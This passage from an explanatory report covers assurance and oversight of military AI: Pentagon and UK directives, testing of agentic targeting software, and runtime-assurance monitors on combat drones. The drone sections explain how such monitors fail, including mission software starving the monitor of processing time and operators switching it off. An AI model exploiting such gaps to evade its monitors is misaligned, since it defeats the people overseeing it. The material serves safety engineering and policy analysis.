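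Frequent updates also make it harder to match records to each other. Under the Pentagon's software acquisition pathway, a set of purchasing rules for programs that change often, programs are expected to deliver new software at least once a year. Suppose testers approve network 12, trained on dataset 8, as part of software build 5.1. Engineers then add pictures of the decoy to make dataset 9, train network 13 on it, and release the network with an unrelated navigation fix as build 5.2. If testers record only the build in their report and engineers record only the network in the training log, an investigator may be unable to tell which dataset was used to train the weapon that fired.

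The fix takes fairly little work. Each build needs a list of the exact networks inside it, each network needs a link to its data and training settings, and each test report needs to identify the build tested. Daedalean kept an archive of this kind for its landing system. The weapon should also report its build number before each mission, because even a complete archive does not show whether a weapon in the field has the latest update. The directive's requirement for auditable data sources supports this kind of record-keeping, but it does not prescribe these links.

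### Testing software that directs other weapons

Software that plans operations is even harder to test. CSIS argues that the important decisions are moving from drones to the command software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and directs many weapons at once. CSIS wants the directive to treat such software as an autonomous weapon if the software can select and engage targets without an operator.

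That seems right, since a review of a drone should include the program that selects its targets. But CSIS also writes that the directive would then cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill", which is much broader and could include a program that sorts intelligence reports. The narrower version is more practical because three senior officials cannot review every such program.

The company Scale AI uses the term "agentic warfare" for AI that plans and carries out a series of actions. Just Security notes that it is unclear where such AI fits in the Pentagon's categories. If the AI only proposes targets and an officer approves each one, the system looks semi-autonomous and would not need senior review.

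Testing the series as a whole is difficult. If an agent chooses between five actions at each of ten steps, there are nearly ten million possible sequences, so testers can try only a small fraction of them. Small chances of error also add up. If an agent has an independent 99% chance of getting each step right, it has only about a 90% chance of getting all ten right.

In practice, an error at one step can affect later steps. If the agent mistakes a convoy of buses for troop transport at step two, its later actions may be reasonable given that error, and testers who look only at the final plan could find it logical. Testers should therefore insert false information at different points and check whether the agent detects it. They should also repeat each scenario, because an agent built on a language model may not act the same way twice, and log every source the agent consulted and every command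 it gave.

The officers who approve the plans need testing too. Suppose testers hide 20 bad plans among 200 and the officers reject 12 of the 20. If the agent produces a bad plan 10% of the time, about 4% of all its plans would be bad but still approved. The figure could be higher in combat, when officers are tired and have less time. It also depends on the kind of mistake, since the agent's bad plans may be the ones that look most convincing to a person.

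### Cuts to the independent testers

The Pentagon is planning for more autonomous weapons while reducing the number of people who check them. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the independent testing office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support. The office's proposed 2027 budget is two-thirds lower than before, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

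Hegseth defended the staff cuts by saying that an internal review had found redundant work and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. Some duplication is likely, since the services have their own testers. Supporters of faster purchasing can also cite a report on weapon testing by the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The GAO notes that programmes have identified problems found during testing as a cause of delay.

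A fault found in late testing was already in the system. The GAO suggests updating the Pentagon's testing policies so that testers can inform development earlier, instead of reacting to its results. This would probably take more of the testers' time. The services' testers also belong to organisations that want the weapons, which is why Congress set up an independent office.

The case against the cuts is especially strong for autonomous weapons. The directive requires the testing office to set standards for realistic operational tests, decide what data the services collect after fielding, and help identify changes that require new tests. Much of this work cannot be redundant, because the methods for doing it with learned weapons barely exist. Some of the office's older work may well be redundant, and cutting that work would be easier to defend.

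The Pentagon's AI office has similar problems. Both senior reviews check that AI weapons are consistent with the department's Responsible AI strategy, a 2022 plan with 64 lines of work. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that 29 of them were unfinished in April 2026. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the division in charge had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

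The GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Four said none of their project's requirements matched the Responsible AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment. EconoTimes notes that the sample is too small to represent the department's AI projects, which number at least 378, and many of those are not weapons. Still, the directive requires monitoring for every weapon that goes through senior review, so it is discouraging that three of the ten did not know whether their system would have it.

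The meaning of "Responsible AI" has also changed. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a January 2026 strategy expanded it to include using models without supplier restrictions that might limit lawful military use. Reviewers may therefore have to apply a different standard even though the directive's wording is the same.

### What Congress has proposed

On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill, which would put much of the directive into law. The Pentagon could then no longer change those parts by itself, as it can now, because only Congress can change a statute. Liang describes the committee as largely supportive of autonomous weapons, and in the draft the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

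The draft would keep the existing senior reviews and specify criteria for testing. People would have to be able to supervise the weapons, stop an attack and take manual control. The services would have to record the data and logic used to select targets, and a central repository would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The testing office, which is losing most of its budget, would have to ensure that the weapons work as expected against adaptive enemies.

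The House committee's version requires the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive, but leaves more of the details to the department. In the summer, Liang was unsure whether the Senate text would win final passage.

The bill was probably still unfinished at the end of November. The Senate draft would also create a command for robotic and autonomous systems, and the Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which it wants to begin operating by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November still allowed that Congress might not pass the legislation the Pentagon wants for this command. According to the memo, the defence secretary could then delegate existing powers. The Senate's tests, targeting records and incident repository remain proposals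 until a final bill passes.

The targeting records would fill the directive's most serious gap for investigators, but "logic" needs a definition. For a hand-written rule, the weapon could record which conditions the target met. A neural network has no explicit list of conditions, so the useful record is its input images, its output and its exact version, which together let an investigator replay the decision.

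A drone that explodes on impact destroys its own recorder, so it has to transmit the record first. At ten one-megabyte images a second, the last minute of video is 600 megabytes, which would take 80 minutes to send over a one-megabit-per-second radio link. A compressed 50-kilobyte picture of the target would take 0.4 seconds, which is feasible unless the enemy is jamming the link. A sensible rule would require the drone to send at least that picture, the time and place, and the software version, and would require the supplier to show how often the transmission gets through.

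The incident repository could help testers notice a fault before it kills anyone, especially if several units report similar near misses. As with NHTSA's crash reports, incident counts alone would not allow fair comparisons, so the services would also need to record the number of missions. They should not take a lack of reports from a unit as proof that the weapon has no faults.

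## Uncrewed combat aircraft: certifying the aircraft apart from its autonomy

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons deals with how a weapon selects and attacks targets. A drone the size of a fighter jet must also be safe to fly, which requires a separate airworthiness approval. The US Air Force is dividing the software of its new combat drones in two so that it can replace the decision-making part without putting that approval in doubt.

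### The aircraft and its "pilot"

The US armed services approve their own aircraft instead of applying to the FAA. In the Air Force, engineers choose the criteria that fit the aircraft from a Pentagon handbook, which covers everything from the structure to the software. The programme then shows that the aircraft meets them, and where it falls short, a senior official can accept the remaining risk. A prototype may get permission for only a limited set of test flights. When nobody is on board, the approval mainly protects people on the ground and in other aircraft.

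For crewed aircraft, this approval has never covered the pilot's judgement, which the service trains and examines separately. The Air Force makes a similar division in its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme, which is developing drones to fly alongside crewed fighters. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the programme, explained on a panel recorded in the Air & Space Forces Association's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026) that flight software makes sure the aircraft flies, stays safe and can do the basics, while mission software contributes what a pilot usually brings to a fight, such as tactics.

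Suppose a fighter pilot uses a tablet to send a drone to patrol an area. The mission software sets the route and the timing of each turn. The flight software moves the control surfaces and keeps the turn from stalling the aircraft or overloading its wings.

The comparison with a pilot is limited because a fault in the mission software is present in every drone that runs it, whereas a pilot's bad habit affects one aircraft at a time. The drones may all make the same mistake on the same day.

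### Runtime assurance, step by step

The division works only if something in the aircraft can stop dangerous commands from the mission software. The general method is runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial from the Air Force's research laboratory, describes how it works. The system repeats the following cycle many times a second.

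1. The untrusted controller proposes a command. This controller can be a neural network, other complicated software or a person.
2. The monitor reads the aircraft's height, speed and attitude, and works out where the command would lead.
3. The monitor compares the result with a safety boundary. Inside the boundary, the aircraft can still recover.
4. A switching rule decides who has control. If the command would take the aircraft over the boundary, the fallback takes over; otherwise the command goes through unchanged.
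5. The trusted fallback flies a simple manoeuvre, such as rolling level and pulling up, until the untrusted controller can safely have control again.

The boundary has to leave room to recover. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer stop in time. An aeroplane cannot stop in flight, so its fallback has to end in a manoeuvre it can sustain, such as circling.

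F-16 fighters already have a system of this kind to keep them from hitting the ground, with the pilot in the role of the untrusted controller. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g, and the jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

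### An altitude limit with numbers

Suppose a drone must stay above 10,000 feet because other aircraft are using the airspace below. Its mission software puts it into a dive, and it is descending at 400 feet per second. The monitor and the fallback need one second to detect the problem, switch control and roll the wings level. The fallback then pulls up at about 4 g, which reduces the rate of descent by 80 feet per second every second.

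The drone loses 400 feet during the first second. It then needs another five seconds to stop descending, during which it loses

400² / (2 × 80) = 1,000 feet.

The whole recovery takes six seconds and 1,400 feet of altitude. With a margin of 300 feet for errors in the altimeter and the calculation, the fallback has to take over at 11,700 feet.

In a gentler descent of 100 feet a second, the recovery takes just over two seconds and about 160 feet, so the switch to the fallback can happen as low as roughly 10,460 feet. A simpler monitor that always switched at 10,500 feet would handle this descent, but in the steep dive it would let the drone sink to 9,100 feet, well into the other aircraft's airspace.

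### How the monitor can fail

These calculations appeal to certifiers because none of them depends on the inner workings of the mission software, which could be a neural network that nobody understands. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the safety checks do not become harder as the untrusted controller becomes more complex. But engineers still have to verify the sensors, the monitor's code, the switch, and the fallback's ability to recover from every situation in which it might take over.

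They also have to verify the numbers the monitor uses, because the drone can drop below the limit even if every line of the monitor's code is correct. If switching and rolling level take two seconds instead of one, the drone loses another 400 feet and ends up 100 feet below the limit. If it is carrying more fuel and weapons than the monitor assumes, it may be able to slow its descent by only 60 feet per second each second. The pull-up then takes about 1,330 feet instead of 1,000, which also uses up the margin.

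A proof about the monitor depends on a model of the aircraft, and Hobbs and colleagues say that the guarantees are invalid if the real system departs significantly from that model. The monitor's predictions also become less reliable the further ahead they extend.

Limits can also conflict. Pulling up to stay above 10,000 feet could take the drone into the path of another aircraft, so the fallback needs a manoeuvre that respects both limits. A monitor that intervenes when there is no danger can spoil the mission, which gives operators a reason to switch it off.

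### What the X-62A showed

The X-62A, also known as VISTA, is a modified F-16 that can run experimental control software with human pilots aboard. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used it to test agents trained by machine learning. According to DARPA, the aircraft made 21 flights for the project between December 2022 and September 2023, and engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during that period. The tests ended with dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human.

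Strauss (2024), in *Up to Speed*, reports that the dogfights began with defensive manoeuvres before the aircraft attacked each other nose to nose. Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI at any time, but DARPA said they never had to during the dogfights. It did not say who won.

The project showed that learned agents could fly a real fighter in close combat and that engineers could change the software quickly between flights. It showed much less about reliability, because there were only 21 flights, hardly more than the 18 approaches in Daedalean's flight tests, and the agents' software kept changing. The safety pilots also did a job that an automatic monitor would have to do on a combat drone.

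A later experiment tested such a monitor on the same aircraft. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 tests run over five flights in September 2024. A human pilot, rather than a learned agent, flew the aircraft and deliberately tried to break the limits, which included a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet.

Their system mixes the pilot's command with the fallback's instead of switching abruptly from one to the other. The fallback's share of control is

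e^(−βh),

where h measures how far the aircraft is from the safety boundary and β sets how early the system steps in. If β gives the fallback half the control at a distance of 200 feet, its share is a quarter at 400 feet and an eighth at 600. At the boundary it has full control. The pilot can therefore fly close to a limit for some time without the system repeatedly taking the controls away and giving them back.

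Singletary and colleagues report that all 14 tests succeeded and that the aircraft stayed between the floor and the ceiling. It briefly exceeded its g-limits by a fraction of a g, which the mathematical model used to design the system does not allow. The model treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind. The excess was harmless here, but it shows that a guarantee that holds for the model may not hold exactly for the aircraft.

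### Who supplies what

The CCA programme depends on the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a government-owned technical standard that defines how mission software connects to an aircraft's flight software. Without it, suppliers would have to customise their software for each aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*. The Air Force calls the resulting purchasing strategy "Mission Autonomy Sold Separately", and it publishes the standard openly, as ExecutiveGov reports.

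General Atomics built the first YFQ-42A prototype and Anduril the first YFQ-44A. In June 2026 the Air Force awarded both companies production contracts. It also chose six companies that may sell it mission software over the next six years, and paid three of them to start competing immediately, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*.

| Company | Aircraft in the first batch | Mission software |
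|---|---|---|
| Anduril | FQ-44 | Lattice; in the funded competition |
| General Atomics | FQ-42 | In the pool of six |
| Collins Aerospace | – | Sidekick; in the funded competition |
| Shield AI | – | Hivemind; in the funded competition |
| Lockheed Martin | – | In the pool of six |
| Northrop Grumman | – | Prism; in the pool of six |

The competition has two six-month phases, and the Air Force expects to choose a main software supplier by summer 2027. It will pay the full licence fee only if the software meets the needs of the people who fly with it.

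In July, the unit that works out how to use the drones practised loading weapons onto a YFQ-44A during an exercise at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Conducts ACE Exercise with CCAs at Creech AFB* (2026). A second batch of aircraft is at the concept stage, which could end by May 2027, according to Novelly's *Up to six designs could move ahead* (2026).

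In June the Air Force spoke of a fleet of more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. By September it wanted at least 500 by 2032, according to *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026).

### Changing the software in mid-air

On 24 February 2026, a YFQ-44A took off and flew to a set point, where Hivemind took over and completed a series of tests. Lattice then replaced Hivemind and repeated them before the aircraft landed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*. Earlier that month, Collins's Sidekick had flown the YFQ-42A for more than four hours while a person on the ground directed it.

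Northrop Grumman has made a similar exchange on a test aircraft called Talon IQ. Hivemind flew a combat patrol, and then Northrop's own Prism took over, according to Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*.

These flights show that the connection works. But in both mid-air exchanges, one of the two programs came from the aircraft's manufacturer, which knew the aircraft best. Exchanging two outsiders' programs on an aircraft that neither had flown would be a harder test. A Shield AI manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine in March that suppliers have to fly both CCA designs in simulation, but that the Air Force had paired each supplier with only one for real flights.

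Estimates of the work involved also vary. According to Open Arsenal's page, software can move between aircraft "in hours rather than months", while the Shield AI manager said that integration takes weeks. Both could be right if the first installation takes weeks and later exchanges take hours. Either estimate may not include the time an independent tester would need to evaluate the result.

### The crash that mission software didn't cause

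On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after taking off from General Atomics' airport in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. A review by the company and the Air Force found that the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* explains that the autopilot is part of the flight software. The fault was therefore in the half of the system that is supposed to be trustworthy.

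General Atomics' standard autopilot had flown nearly 700,000 sorties, but it was for drones that do not manoeuvre hard. The company's president said in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026) that the new fighter autopilot had made only about 43 flights.

The new autopilot also contains the limits that protect the aircraft from dangerous commands. This weakens the design because a wrong weight estimate could disrupt both normal flight control and those limits. The public explanations do not cover whether the limits failed too. An assessor should ask whether the monitor gets its weight estimate from the same calculation as the autopilot and, if so, what would reveal an error in it.

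Test flights resumed after about six weeks. General Atomics said "technical authorities" had endorsed the new software after a stringent evaluation, according to Defense One (2026). Dividing the software helped here because investigators could trace the fault to the autopilot, so the mission software suppliers did not have to redesign anything. Anduril's aircraft also kept flying during the pause.

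### Can the Air Force change suppliers without starting again?

Air & Space Forces Magazine writes that Shield AI and Collins can update their software "without worrying about the safety of the aircraft itself". Hobbs and colleagues support this in principle, saying that engineers need not repeat the safety verification when the untrusted controller changes. But they add that runtime assurance does not replace the need for some confidence in that controller.

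One reason is that no real monitor is perfect. Suppose the fallback fails once in every 10,000 uses. If one supplier's software needs it once every 100 flight hours, a recovery will fail once in a million hours. If another supplier's software flies more aggressively and needs it every hour, a recovery will fail once in 10,000 hours. Failed recoveries would then be a hundred times more frequent, even though the flight software had not changed. The Air Force should therefore count how often a replacement needs the fallback, in simulation and in flight, before accepting it.

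The mission software must also be unable to bypass the monitor. If both run on the same computer, badly written mission software could use so much processing time that the monitor reacts late. A-GRA can ensure that commands arrive in the right form, but a supplier still has to show that its software cannot interfere in other ways.

Much of the approval should remain valid when the mission software changes, including the evidence about the structure, the engine and the flight controls. The table, which is not Air Force policy, shows one way an authority could treat different changes.

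| Change | Airworthiness evidence | Mission tests |
|---|---|---|
| New mission software | Keep most of it; check for interference and count interventions | Repeat |
| Same mission software on another aircraft | The other aircraft needs its own | Repeat those that depend on speed, turning or sensors |
| New flight software | Repeat for every function it affects | Repeat where the aircraft responds differently |
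| New weapon or fuel tank | Repeat the weight, balance and recovery calculations | Repeat those that depend on range or turning |

This is a real saving for the Air Force and makes it easier for a software company to enter the market without building an aircraft. But the last column lists a lot of work, and a new supplier has to do nearly all of it.

### Flying safely and doing the wrong thing

The airworthiness approval covers whether the drone can fly safely, so it may not cover dangers that arise from an otherwise normal flight. The most obvious is an attack on the wrong target, which is a matter for the weapons review, but others don't involve weapons.

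In a large operation, each group of aircraft has its own block of airspace. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the unit experimenting with the drones, told the Air & Space Forces Association's panel that everyone in a group of 150 aircraft has to trust an autonomous one to stay in its block. Suppose the drone's block is from 20,000 to 22,000 feet, and its mission software takes it gently down to 18,000. The speed, the load on the wings and the height above the ground are normal, so nothing triggers the flight software to intervene, even though the drone may be about to hit a crewed fighter.

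The Air Force could give the monitor the limits of the block, as Singletary and colleagues did with their floor and ceiling. Somebody would then have to enter the limits before every mission and update them when the plan changed, because a monitor with the wrong limits would keep the drone in the wrong place.

Changing software during a mission creates another danger, which is that information may be lost in the switch. In the February flight, Lattice only had to repeat a set of tests. In combat, the new program would need information on which orders the old one had received, which of them the pilot had since cancelled, and where the friendly aircraft were. Jensen expects dozens of people to deal with a drone in a day, so there will be many chances to lose such information even without a software change.

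Pilots' trust in one supplier's software doesn't automatically transfer to its replacement either. Helfrich said pilots at first wanted to see and control everything the drone did, but asked for less information after watching it perform a task hundreds of times in simulation. Those successes are evidence only about the software used in them, and a pilot who has learned to ignore its routine behaviour could miss a warning sign in the new software.

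It therefore matters who does the mission tests. The manufacturers lead the early testing, an Air Force team at Edwards evaluates the aircraft independently, and Jensen's unit assesses how useful they are in operations. Jensen described his unit's work as learning and trying ideas "rather than worrying about validation and verification of system requirements". That is sensible for an experimental unit, provided that somebody else does the validation and verification. Jensen would also like to report a problem after a flight and have new software the next morning, which would leave time for simulations but not for new flight tests.

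The crews also want to know why a drone did what it did. After a flight, pilots question one another until they establish whether a mistake came from what somebody saw, decided or did. For the drones, software engineers have instead been searching through code and results, which Jensen considers unworkable in a pilots' debriefing. He wants to ask a language model what the drone did and why. His unit is working with MIT's Lincoln Laboratory on ARCADE, an AI debriefing assistant described in the laboratory's *Human-AI mission debrief enters Air Force through ARCADE*.

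An assistant like this could save a lot of time finding the right moment in the records. Like explanations for airline pilots, its account of the reasons could be plausible but wrong, so the Air Force should first test it on simulated missions with planted faults.

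## Britain's directive on dependable AI in defence

Since November 2024, Britain has had a directive for nearly all military AI, from personnel software to drones that look for tanks. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), better known as JSP 936, adds to Britain's rules for a combat drone's weapons and airworthiness. The US armed services review those two separately.

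The directive binds the ministry's staff and applies to suppliers through the contracts those staff write. It uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for good practice. Even the compulsory requirements are partly aspirational. The cover note calls the directive an "ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were still in development, and it tells teams that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan how to comply.

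### The five principles

The directive turns five ethical principles from 2022 into requirements:

- **Human-centricity:** assess the effects on everyone the system touches, including the targets of military action.
- **Responsibility:** name the people who answer for each part of the system's life.
- **Understanding:** make sure the relevant people understand the system and its outputs.
- **Bias and harm mitigation:** look for unwanted bias and harm, and reduce them.
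- **Reliability:** show that the system is reliable, robust and secure.

Under "understanding", the ministry concedes that a network's individual decisions can be impossible to explain in human terms. It argues that "what matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems", which people can judge from tests. The British text fairly clearly does not require anybody to be able to explain why a network chose a particular object, a question the Pentagon's directive leaves open. Designers, operators, civilians and allies each need only enough understanding for their own role. Models "should" also give suitable explanations and measures of uncertainty.

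This position is realistic for image recognition, but it depends on how closely the tests resemble combat. An investigator also can't use test results to establish what happened in a particular attack, and JSP 936 doesn't explicitly require each decision to be recorded. A buyer who wants such records has to require them in the contract.

"Reliability" means that a system achieves the intended results within acceptable limits (reliable), responds appropriately to inputs outside its intended design (robust), and resists accidents and attacks (secure). The ministry sets no failure rate, so each project must define its own targets and demonstrate them with a level of confidence that matches the risk.

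When AI replaces people or older technology, a project may aim for performance that is "globally at least equivalent". A system can meet that target while making more mistakes of a particular kind. Suppose human analysts look at 900 military vehicles and 100 buses and misidentify 5% of each, or 45 military vehicles and five buses. A network misses only 18 of the military vehicles but mistakes 12 buses for military vehicles. It makes 30 mistakes instead of 50, but puts more than twice as many buses in danger. An assessor should ask for separate targets for the mistakes that could kill civilians.

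### Who approves which risk

Each use of AI gets an ethical risk rating, based on how likely harm is and how bad it would be. The rating determines who must approve the project.

| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The ministry's second most senior civil servant, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Major | A body for the whole of defence, such as the committee that approves investments |
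| Moderate or minor | The service or organisation running the project, which may delegate the decision |

Teams must refer weapons and "novel and contentious" uses of AI to the ministry's AI policy unit if the risk is high enough to require top-level ownership.

The rating is based on residual risk, the risk that remains if the planned safeguards work as intended. Suppose a network wrongly marks ten civilian vehicles as tanks, and the plan assumes operators will catch nine of the errors. If tired operators catch only six, four vehicles remain in danger instead of one, and the project might have needed a more senior official's approval. The team should therefore test the safeguards before settling the rating.

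Each part of the ministry also has a Responsible AI Senior Officer. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report on these officers' first year, lists 17 organisations that have one. The officers set up procedures and submit annual statements backed by auditable evidence, but they do not test or certify systems, and JSP 936 creates no equivalent of EASA for military AI. Under JSP 936, project leaders are to inform these officers about "medium or high risk" systems, although neither term appears on the five-step scale.

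### The same standard for bought systems

The directive requires the same level of confidence in AI from outside suppliers as in AI made in-house. Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025) records that defence minister Luke Pollard repeated this rule in October 2025 when asked about transparency and testing in private contracts. Without the rule, a project team could avoid difficult questions by buying a finished product.

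The evidence is harder to get from a supplier, though. CETaS (2024), a British research centre on security and technology, lists opaque supply chains and a lack of robust security testing among the risks of third-party AI. Under JSP 936, suppliers may withhold some information for good reasons, such as protecting intellectual property, but teams should then find other ways to understand the system.

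One way is to test the network on the ministry's own images. That checks its performance but may not reveal sabotage. If somebody altered the training data so that the network ignores any tank with a certain painted mark, 10,000 test images without the mark would show nothing wrong. The supplier could instead put the confidential material in a sealed module of the safety case. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which reports on a German research project, discusses this approach and its limits. An assessor who can't open the module has to trust its conclusion.

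Most suppliers also build on other people's software, including open-source libraries. The directive allows this, but the supplier must give "compelling arguments" that such software does not undermine confidence in the product.

### One supplier's documents

Suppose a small company sells a neural network that marks armoured vehicles in a drone's video, and an operator decides whether to attack. The company and its customer would need roughly these documents.

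| Document | Contents | What an assessor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical risk assessment | Who could come to harm, how badly and how likely, and the planned safeguards | Whether the right official approved the project, and whether the safeguards work |
| Data provenance record | Where each image came from, who handled and labelled it, and the right to use it | Whether the images suit the ODD, and whether anybody could have tampered with them |
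| Model card | The network's purpose, performance, assumptions and known weaknesses | Whether the planned use matches the conditions of the tests |
| System card | The camera, radio link, display, operator and surroundings | Whether the network's results still hold in the whole system |
| Safety case | The argument that the drone is safe enough for its stated use | Whether the evidence supports each claim, and whether the network's hazards are included |
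| Monitoring and change records | Performance in service, and the tests of each new version | Whether the drone is still within its ODD, and whether an update caused new faults |

JSP 936 requires the information that a model card would contain but does not prescribe the format. The Defence AI Centre, the ministry's technical hub for AI, has since published a handbook with templates. Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, a law firm's guide to the handbook, describes model cards as short documents that are updated over time and system cards as a "single source of truth" about risks in the wider system.

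The two cards are most useful together. For example, the model card might report that the network finds 94% of tanks in daylight, from below 1,500 metres, in uncompressed video. If the system card shows that the drone usually flies at 2,000 metres and compresses its video to save bandwidth, the 94% figure does not apply to its usual flights, even though both cards are accurate.

The data must be split into three separate sets, as in aviation, but the names differ. The ministry uses "test data" for what EASA calls the validation set and "verification data" for what EASA calls the test set. A separate team must use the verification data to check the finished network. A supplier to both markets could easily send the ministry a "test" result in EASA's sense, which the ministry would call a verification result.

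The directive also wants data that reflect real-world distributions but are balanced, so that the network sees enough examples of rare objects. These aims can conflict. Suppose half the training images show a tank, and on such images the network is right nine times out of ten when it reports 90% confidence. In the field, only one image in 50 shows a tank. If nothing else changes, the odds that a 90% report is correct are

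9 × (2 / 98) ≈ 0.18,

which is a probability of only about 16%. Balanced training data can still be the right choice, but the supplier has to correct the confidence figures, and the verification team should use a realistic mix of images.

*The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) reports that Britain signed a deal in August 2026 that lets it train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data, which has made provenance more pressing. Ukrainian images are probably far more realistic than those from a British training area, but the ministry must be able to document their history from the moment of collection, which may be difficult on a front line. JSP 936 also calls for training images from sensors like those on the target system, so the ministry may need to compare the Ukrainian images with those from the British drone's camera.

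The safety case for the whole drone must include hazards specific to the network, such as failures caused by missing data. JSP 936 acknowledges that the usual trace from requirements to code often fails for learned software. The supplier must instead show that the training algorithm and data requirements together meet the intent of the original requirement. The directive suggests supporting this with several measurements, including how well the tests cover the operational design domain and the structural coverage of the model, though structural coverage may add little for a neural network.

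After an update, the team must test old behaviour as well as new. Suppose the supplier retrains the network to recognise a new decoy, and its mistakes on 10,000 verification images fall from 800 to 700. But of the 200 ambulances in the set, it now marks 40 as armoured vehicles, up from four. The update would look like an improvement from the overall figure alone, so assessors should see the results for each kind of vehicle before and after every change.

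### The first two years

In October 2025 the UK Ministry of Defence said its implementation of responsible AI was "at a formative stage". More than half of its organisations had introduced AI ethics guidance and training. The biggest problem in all the officers' statements was a shortage of qualified staff. The organisations also said they urgently needed more consistent contract terms, and warned that inexperienced buyers could duplicate work and frustrate suppliers.

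The admissions are useful, but the report only summarises the ministry's self-assessments. It claims that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity, but it doesn't state how many systems have each risk rating or how many projects officials have refused, so readers can't tell whether the approval process has ever stopped anything.

*AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines the directive's requirements and identifies eight areas of difficulty. These include the adequacy of evidence and argument, the management of evidence, human-AI interaction and ethics, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, an automated summary. Cockburn and Farrow consider the directive a sound foundation that still needs better methods, more guidance and more capable organisations. They rely on their interpretation of the text, which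 can show where projects are likely to struggle but not how often they do. In its own report, the ministry likewise says that turning policy into usable guidance for particular systems is unfinished work.

The duties in JSP 936 can fail to reach everyday practice. The directive requires teams to monitor AI in service, but CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* finds that this requirement has yet to be written into specific contract terms. A supplier whose contract ends at delivery has little reason to look for faults afterwards. The directive also requires documents made with AI to be labelled as such. According to Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, a freedom of information request in November 2026 revealed that the ministry does not centrally track AI use in its policy documents and leaves staff to verify the output. Low-risk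 use of office tools is exempt, so the lack of central tracking need not be a breach, but it makes the rule hard to audit.

Cole and Wilkinson want mandatory testing and more transparency. JSP 936 already makes testing formally compulsory, but it lets projects tailor requirements they can't meet, provided they assess and manage the extra risk. The ministry can also rewrite the directive at any time.

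### The AI Model Arena

The ministry has made more visible progress with the AI Model Arena, a platform that tests rival suppliers' models on the same task. The Defence AI Centre developed it with the British company Advai and a government investment fund, and it went live in March 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence*. The platform can assess up to 100 models at once for performance, reliability, robustness and security, using tests based partly on JSP 936, according to the Defence AI Centre's *Launching the AI Model Arena*.

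A recent UK Ministry of Defence competition closely resembles the hypothetical supplier's case. Its September 2026 notice, *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability*, invited companies to submit models that detect military objects for a swarm of autonomous drones. The first stage was due to run from 16 September to 11 October. The best suppliers would then work with military users on more representative data until 30 October, and a third stage would follow in early 2027.

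A common test is clearly better than comparing sales brochures or results that each company obtained on its own images. It also lets a small company show that its model works before it has a long record in defence. But the highest score tends to overstate the winning model's accuracy. Suppose 100 models are all exactly 90% accurate, and the Arena tests each on 1,000 images. Chance alone would typically move each score by about one percentage point in either direction. If the models make their mistakes independently, the best of the 100 will score about 92.4% on average. The ministry can correct for this by testing the finalists again on new images.

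The Arena also gives suppliers feedback so they can improve their models. This is helpful, provided the final decision is based on images that no supplier has had feedback on.

The Defence AI Centre says the approach will "ultimately deliver the same insight as more intensive review techniques". That seems too optimistic, because a score cannot show where the training data came from, whether the supplier had the right to use it, or what an operator will do with a wrong answer. In the same announcement, the Centre says that more comprehensive testing will follow before deployment, which better describes the Arena's place in the process. The ministry is short of the staff who will have to do the remaining work. Outside firms could do some of it, although CETaS and CSEP's *Growing the UK’s AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* describes obstacles for both buyers and sellers in that market.

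### Nimrod XV230

The safety case is supposed to bring all this evidence together. The one for the RAF's Nimrod patrol aircraft is a notorious example of a safety case that failed. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in mid-air and exploded before the crew could land, killing all 14 people on board.

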